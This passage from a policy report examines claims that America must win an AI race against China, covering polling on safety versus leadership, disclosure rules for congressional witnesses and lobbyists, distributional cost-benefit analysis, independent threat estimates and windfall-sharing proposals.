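Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected the choice. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about 56 percent of the time against 44. But in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so those pairs can't show a preference. In the rest, safety must have won by about 60 to 40. That is much closer than the 76 to 12 in *Trump and AI*, partly because respondents had to weigh two other features and couldn't answer "not sure", and partly because the figure covers all seven countries.

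The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weakest in China and India. Chinese respondents leaned toward safety, but the gap was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.072; if they had no preference, a gap this large would still appear about 7 times in 100). Yet agreement that AI "requires regulation" was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese respondents don't appear to be demanding that their government sacrifice safety to win, though they may give less weight to safety than Americans do. People living under censorship may also hold back criticism of a national priority, even in an anonymous survey.

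The experiment doesn't establish what people would do in a race, because no proposal mentioned a rival or the consequences of falling behind one. The two aims also weren't equally appealing, since "people's safety" directly benefits the respondent, while "technological innovation" is abstract and may benefit someone else. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by describing AI's benefits and risks at similar length before each set of choices.

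### Who the average leaves out

Pew's 43 percent averages groups that disagree. The table gives the share of each group that calls American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and the share that calls it not too or not at all important.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
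| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% | 29% |

Someone who says that America must win is therefore expressing a view that is common among people over 65 and uncommon among people under 30, who will live longest with the results. More people under 30 dismiss American leadership than value it. In the Fox News poll reported by Balara, 54 percent of voters under 30 thought AI would increase income inequality over the next five years, compared with 33 percent of those 65 and over. Neither pollster asked whether one opinion causes the other, but people who doubt that they will share in AI's gains have less reason to care which country wins.

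Polls conflict on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. Voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favor a careful approach in the Fox poll, and people under 30 were more concerned about speed than those over 60 in AP-NORC's. But the AI Policy Institute found that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose with age, from 41 percent of voters aged 18–34 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. It used online panels that people sign up for themselves, which pollsters trust least for young adults, while Fox and AP-NORC recruited people at random. The questions also differed, and a person can be excited about AI and still want companies to take more care.

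Half of Americans with a bachelor's degree told Pew Research Center that AI leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 39 percent of those without one. Across all seven countries combined, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. The officials, executives and commentators who talk about winning the race come mostly from that group. They may sincerely think the public shares their priorities because the people they know do.

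Republicans and Democrats differ less on AI than the argument in Washington suggests. In AP-NORC's survey, 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76 percent of Democrats. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support some government restrictions aimed at China. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72 percent of them supported export controls on AI software and hardware, compared with 61 percent of Democrats. Companies have often defended barring states from regulating AI as a way to beat China, but only 20 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of all voters would support such a ban.

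Voters have few ways to turn these preferences into policy. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. A voter who wants both stricter testing and a firm line on chips may have to look to different parties for them, and will choose candidates mainly on other issues.

The data contain even less evidence of a shared Western view. Majorities or pluralities in France, Canada and the United Kingdom told Public First that China was the leading AI power, and only 23 percent of Germans saw the United States as dominant, Dahlkamp reports. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, British and German respondents preferred international rules for AI, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

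## Ways to make the beneficiaries of race claims explicit

Pollsters who asked voters to weigh AI safety against an American lead seldom told them which companies would profit from the lead or which towns would bear the burden. Officials and executives who make race claims seldom identify them either. Legislators, reporters and voters can ask them to, and some existing congressional and White House procedures could help get an answer.

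### Six questions for a race claim

The questions below combine the roles in securitization theory, the arithmetic of unequal shares and the record of earlier arms races; they don't come from a published checklist. The closest published advice is in Holland Michel's *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (2023), a paper for the think tank Chatham House. He asks policymakers to notice when a policy depends on an assumption that lacks firm evidence, to work out whom the assumption serves, and to consider its opposite.

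1. **Who is speaking?** The answer should cover the speaker's employer and investments as well as their title.
2. **Who is "we"?** It matters whether the people in this group have any way to refuse.
3. **What counts as winning, and by when?** Without a date, nobody can tell when the sacrifices should end.
4. **Who gains from the measure?** A company can profit from the repeal of a rule even if China wins the race, so the question is about the measure and not the victory.
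5. **Who bears its cost?** Costs include added risk, and some of them fall on people abroad.
6. **What evidence would change the conclusion?** A speaker who can't name any is asking for trust.

The table applies them to two claims. The White House used the AI race to argue for fewer rules on American companies, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic used it to argue for tighter rules on chip sales.

| Question | Removing rules (Action Plan, July 2025) | Export controls (Amodei, January 2025) |
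|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Three officials, two of them from the industry | Chief executive of a company that competes with Chinese developers |
| "We" | The United States, then its private sector | The United States and other democracies |
| Winning | Global leadership, with no date | Getting AI that surpasses almost everyone at almost everything, around 2026 or 2027 |
| Who gains | AI developers, and companies under federal investigation | American developers and, over time, Chinese chipmakers |
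| Who pays | People whom the rules protected, and states that keep strict AI laws | Nvidia, Chinese developers and the people who use their models |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | None named | None named, but the dates and chip numbers are checkable |

### The Action Plan's case for removing rules

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues for deregulation in one sentence, saying that the private sector must be free of red tape to keep the lead. On that basis, the budget office must work with every agency to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Agencies that fund AI must consider a state's AI laws before awarding money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must review the investigations it opened under Biden and try to change past orders that "unduly burden" AI innovation.

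One result of the Action Plan had very little to do with China. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce detailed fake ones. In December 2025 the commission set the order aside, citing the Action Plan. Rytr benefited, while shoppers who rely on reviews and honest sellers whose competitors post fake praise lost some protection. The order may have been a mistake from the start, since both Republican commissioners had objected in 2024 that it punished Rytr for what its users might do. That is a reasonable argument about liability, and it doesn't depend on competition with China.

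Those likely to benefit quickly recognized the opportunity. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe for its clients, described a company's ability to advance American competitiveness as "a skeleton key for unlocking federal government support".

The White House collected evidence by asking businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, but it did not ask which rules prevent harm. It blames slow adoption of AI by hospitals and other large organizations on distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. This explanation also weakens its case, because repealing rules would help with the regulation but wouldn't supply the missing standards, and it could increase the distrust. A stronger version of the claim would name a rule, the delay it causes and the harm it prevents,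 and then compare the delay with an American lead of some months.

### An AI company's case for export controls

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything to arrive around 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that if China could get those chips, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI than the United States would. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead for a while, and might keep the lead because AI can help build better AI.

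This claim is much easier to check than the White House's, because it includes a date and a quantity. At the end of 2027 anyone can ask whether such AI exists and how many chips Chinese developers have. Amodei also wrote that he did not want to deny people in China the benefits of AI for science and medicine. The controls can't easily allow only those uses, since the same chips can train a model for hospitals and a model for an army. The controls therefore also harm Chinese patients and researchers, whom his "we" leaves out.

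Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, but export controls also hurt Nvidia, a company it depends on. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei has been asking the government to restrict one of his own investors' sales. Two months earlier, Anthropic had stopped serving companies with majority Chinese owners, at a cost an executive put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These choices are some evidence that Amodei believes his warning, though the sums are small compared with what Anthropic would gain if the controls kept its Chinese competitors behind permanently.

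Amodei explained why DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed, but he was less clear about what would. One possible sign of failure is a Chinese chip industry that can meet nearly all domestic demand.

### Disclosure by witnesses and advisers

People who make race claims could themselves disclose much about whose interests they represent. In January 1997 the House of Representatives began requiring witnesses to disclose federal grants and contracts, under a rule that supporters called Truth in Testimony. The House added funding from foreign governments in 2015, after The New York Times reported on foreign gifts to think tanks. In January 2021, according to Responsible Statecraft, it added fiduciary roles, such as director or officer, which carry a duty to act for an organization.

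The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes the current disclosure rule for witnesses at House hearings. Witnesses from outside government must list any money related to the hearing that they or the organizations they represent received from the federal government or foreign governments in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they are fiduciaries of any organization with an interest in the hearing's subject. The committee must publish the forms no later than a day after the testimony.

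When Alexandr Wang told a House committee in April 2025 that America had to win, the rule therefore covered Scale AI's related defense contracts and his position as its chief executive. It did not require him to estimate what his recommendations were worth to Scale. It also doesn't cover most private money, so a think tank expert doesn't have to disclose gifts to their employer from Nvidia or from a foundation that fears AI.

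The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, checked how well the rule worked at hearings from 2016 to 2018, before the House tightened it. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* reports that about 77 percent of outside witnesses at the Armed Services Committee had no form online. Witnesses decided for themselves what "related" meant. The United Arab Emirates gave the Atlantic Council, a think tank, at least $1 million in 2017. But none of the council's witnesses at the three committees in the study disclosed any related foreign money, even at hearings on Syria, where the Emirates had taken part in the war. Experts could also avoid disclosing an employer's donors by testifying as individuals, although committee members usually introduced them by their job titles.

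POGO also found that the only penalty for breaking the rule was the risk that a member might criticize the witness on the House floor. The Senate, which later held the six "Oversight of AI" hearings, had no equivalent rule at the time.

In November 2021 Representative Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed closing the loophole for witnesses who testify as individuals. According to Axios' *First look* (2021), his resolution would have required all House witnesses to list foreign governments that funded the research groups employing them. The resolution had 47 Republican sponsors and no Democratic ones, and LegiScan's *US HR805* (2021) records that it died in the Rules Committee.

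Advisers are harder to check than witnesses because part-time government advisers usually file financial disclosures that ethics officials can see but the public cannot. Congress could extend the House rule to the Senate and to public commissions like the one Eric Schmidt chaired. It could also add a line asking speakers which of their recommendations would bring money to them, their employers or their employers' largest donors. Speakers would still be reporting on themselves, but giving a false written answer is riskier than saying nothing.

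### Lobbying reports and election money

Companies that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports under a 1995 law. The reports list the client, the amount spent, the subjects, and which chambers or agencies the lobbyists contacted. They don't have to include what the lobbyists argued. A reader could learn that a chip company lobbied on export controls, but not whether it told one office that chip sales abroad would protect national security and told another that they would create jobs.

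The public record is better when the government asks for comments in writing. Liu could count the mentions of China in OpenAI's recommendations for the Action Plan only because the company's submission was public. Phone calls leave no such record. Reporters pieced together who had called Trump before he postponed his AI order in May 2026, and two of the people they named disputed the account. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won the 2025 reversal on H20 chips by lobbying in person.

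A partial remedy exists in the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' rules before they take effect and since 1993 has had to publish a log of its meetings with outsiders about those rules. A similar log for executive orders would have settled who called in May 2026, if the White House had kept it honestly. Presidents would resist, with some justification, because people give less candid advice on the record. Limiting the log to callers with a financial stake in the order would meet part of that objection.

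Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofit groups that also spend on elections need not. Bills to make nonprofits name their large election donors have failed in Congress repeatedly since 2010. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules, so that voters can see who funds election spending, and stricter enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates. It compares the AI donors to the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily on elections for several years to resist regulation.

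Fuller disclosure of donations would show who gives but not what they want. Donors on both sides say America must win, so a voter would have to match each donor to the bills it supports. Reporters and groups like the Campaign Legal Center can do that if they have the donors' names.

### Regulatory analysis that shows who gains and who pays

Federal agencies must already estimate the benefits and costs of their most important rules, following *Circular A-4*, which the budget office issued in 2003. In traditional analysis, a rule passes if everyone's gains add up to more than everyone's losses. A dollar counts the same whoever receives it, so a rule can pass even if one group gets all the gains and another bears all the costs.

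The Biden administration's November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 let agencies give more weight to gains and losses that fell on poorer people. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025) reports that the recommended weights used an elasticity of 1.4, which determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Someone with half the median income gets a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and someone with four times the median gets about 0.14.

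Suppose dropping a rule on data centers brings $100 million to investors with four times the median income and adds $60 million to the electricity bills of households with half the median income. The traditional total is a net gain of $40 million. With the weights, the investors' gain counts as $14 million and the households' loss as $158 million, for a net loss of $144 million.

The budget office rescinded the revised *Circular A-4* in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Agencies had applied the revision to proposed rules for less than a year. In April the office also rescinded the revision of a related circular on federal spending programs and restored guidelines from 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

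Many economists had disliked the weights. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft for the budget office, objected in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that a weighted total mixes two questions, whether a rule makes the country richer and whether its effects are fair. He would show the unweighted total and a separate breakdown by group, leaving politicians to decide how much each group should count. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, suggest adding a separate calculation for low-income people, which they think administrations of either party might accept. Both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush and warn that they may be biased, because Biden's officials changed practices they had helped establish.

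An unweighted breakdown would be enough to test most race claims. It could have a row each for AI developers, chip designers, workers, authors, towns with data centers and people abroad. Cordes notes that the relevant groups may be geographical, which fits data centers. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should also report effects outside the United States separately, so an honest analysis of the November 2026 chip rule would include a row for data center operators in Malaysia and Brazil.

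Filling in the rows is difficult because losses can shift from one group to another. In Cordes's example, producers who must cut carbon emissions may pass the cost to workers through lower wages and to customers through higher prices. A ban on chip sales to China starts as a loss to Nvidia, but if Nvidia sells the same chips to American developers instead, its Chinese customers bear most of the loss. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham, Krutilla and colleagues, 2025) examines the modeling and data problems, which Graham and Noe call daunting for any widespread use of income weights.

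The current administration has also weakened ordinary benefit-cost analysis. An October 2025 memo cut the time OIRA gets to review deregulation from 90 days to 28. According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), the memo also lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". A January 2025 order tells agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. The Cato Institute criticizes these changes in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, and its criticism carries extra weight because the libertarian think tank usually welcomes repeals.

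The requirement covers only agency rules, so even a perfect analysis would miss most decisions made in the name of the race. Of the ten decisions rated in the table of race arguments, only the chip restrictions of 2022 and the data center rule of 2026 were agency rules. The others were vetoes, votes, presidential orders, licensing choices and a military strategy. Congress could ask its own budget office for the same breakdown before it votes.

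### Threat estimates from people with no stake

Even when officials know who gains from a measure, they can't judge whether China is catching up without an estimate from people whose budgets and sales don't depend on the answer. During the missile gap debate, the agencies with the most to gain gave the highest estimates.

Congress addressed a similar problem in 1974 by creating the Congressional Budget Office, so that it would not have to rely on the president's figures. The office estimates what bills will cost, and some House committees won't consider a bill without its estimate. It also publishes reviews of how accurate its past forecasts were, which lobbyists and generals rarely do. A small office for AI, or a team in an existing one, could estimate the gaps between American and Chinese models, chips and military uses of AI, and how fast each gap is changing.

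The Action Plan calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly and jointly assess how widely U.S. and rival security services use AI. It also tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to study Chinese models and publish evaluations of their bias "as appropriate". But the officials who control these assessments also promote American AI. When the center published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance.

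Published country rankings are a poor substitute for naming the beneficiaries. Holland Michel found that one well-known index gave the same weight to having a national AI strategy as to the share of people who use the internet. Other indexes relied on LinkedIn users' self-reported skills. Governments still set targets based on these rankings. Poland's AI policy, for example, included a goal of reaching the top ten.

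An estimate is also of limited use without a stated uncertainty. Since the failure over Iraq's weapons, American intelligence analysts have had to use standard terms, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Numerical forecasts let outsiders check how accurate a forecaster has been. Suppose that each year for five years an agency gives a 60 percent chance that a Chinese model will overtake the best American one within twelve months, while an independent office says 20 percent, and it happens once. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. The agency scores 0.32 and the office 0.16. Someone who always said zero would score 0.20, which is worse than the office, so forecasts can be penalized for being too low as well as too high.

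The office's independence would be hard to protect because the people who know most about Chinese AI often work for AI companies, security agencies or groups with a position on the race, and an office that hired none of them would know too little. It could hire from several sides and publish the dissents, as the intelligence agencies did when the Army and Navy disagreed with the Air Force in 1961. It could also release old estimates on a fixed schedule.

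### Giving the public a share of the prize

Some proposals would make the "we" of a race claim more accurate by giving ordinary people part of the winnings. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extreme profits, with "extreme" measured against the output of the whole world economy. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely and the promise cost little, and courts could enforce the contract later.

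Suppose a company promised half of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion. No company has ever earned that much. If one earned $2 trillion, it would owe half of the remaining $800 billion, or $400 billion. That is about $49 for each person on Earth or about $1,200 for each American, so how many people "we" includes matters as much here as in any race claim.

Sharing could also make the race less dangerous. A team that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less enmity toward it, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with less enmity take more precautions. A windfall clause would have this effect only if some of the money went to the losers or to people they care about. For example, an American company that promised its windfall only to Americans would not reassure its Chinese rivals.

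The company in the opening example of the share model would refuse the risky shortcut only if it promised to give away more than three-quarters of its winnings. If it gave away half, its bias ratio would fall from 10 to 5, and it would still accept a gamble that is bad for the country. Sharing the prize would not make the gamble itself any better, because it would not change the expected losses.

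Companies could also avoid paying. One that spends all its revenue on new data centers reports no profit, and one that moves its most valuable business to an affiliate may leave little for the clause to reach. The closest a leading developer came to such a promise was OpenAI's 2019 cap on its investors' returns, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025. In exchange, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company's shares and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, choose where the money goes. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the pledge is personal and they choose the recipients.

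Governments can take a share directly. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays each resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. In August 2025 the federal government took about 10 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, in return for grants it had mostly already promised. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury is also putting $1,000 into a stock market account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, so those children will own a little of every large listed AI company. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, but left open who would pay into it. A company losing voters' support has an obvious reason to make such an offer, though the offer could be a good one.

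The public gains from a government stake in a company only if the money reaches people, and the government's shares in Intel benefit the Treasury first. Owning shares also gives the government a reason to regulate the company less strictly. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, the government acquired a financial interest in sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds. Putting the shares in a separate fund whose managers have no say over regulation would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because voters who receive dividends may also come to prefer high profits to strict tests.

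### Objections

Disclosure can turn into a personal attack. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Truth in Testimony* describes the rule of that name, sponsored by Republican Representative John Doolittle, as a continuation of Republican efforts to limit lobbying by groups that took federal money. The original rule required witnesses to disclose government grants but not corporate gifts, so it exposed some witnesses more than others. Questions about foreign money could also subject a Chinese American scientist who once held a grant from a Chinese university to the sort of suspicion that the China Initiative encouraged. The best protection is to ask everyone the same questions, limit them to recent money connected with the measure, and leave out family, birthplace and past associations. Some experts would still stay away rather than fill in the form, and Congress would lose their knowledge.

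Forecasting gains is also difficult. An analyst who predicted that the H20 reversal would bring Nvidia billions in revenue would have been wrong about the amount, because Beijing discouraged purchases, but right about who stood to benefit. The direction and a rough range are usually enough to judge a race claim. Companies make such forecasts for their investors every quarter, so a company that says it can't estimate its gain from a rule probably hasn't tried.

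Some of the evidence is secret. A House committee can vote to close a hearing when testimony would endanger national security, and the Armed Services Committee can vote to close up to five additional days of hearings. A government that published everything it knew about Chinese laboratories would lose its sources, just as Eisenhower would have lost his spy flights. But the financial stake behind a claim is seldom secret, so a witness can disclose it in public and give the evidence in private. Agencies can also publish a conclusion and its probability without revealing how they reached it. Outsiders then have to trust the agency until it releases the evidence, which may take decades.

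The most serious objection to naming the beneficiaries is that audiences may discount a true warning once they learn that the speaker profits from it. Executives at AI companies are among the first to see a new danger, and nearly all of them have something to gain. A warning from someone who profits is weak evidence of danger, but it would be a mistake to become more skeptical of the danger after hearing it.

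An experiment suggests that people can also discount a disclosed interest too little. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt that the warning excused them. The volunteers did not correct for it enough, and their guesses were worse than those of volunteers whose advisers did not disclose the incentive. A Senate hearing is very different, because opponents can point out a conflict of interest and reporters can investigate it. The volunteers also had no second opinion to compare with the advice. Legislators would be in a better position if they received an independent office's estimate alongside the company's warning.
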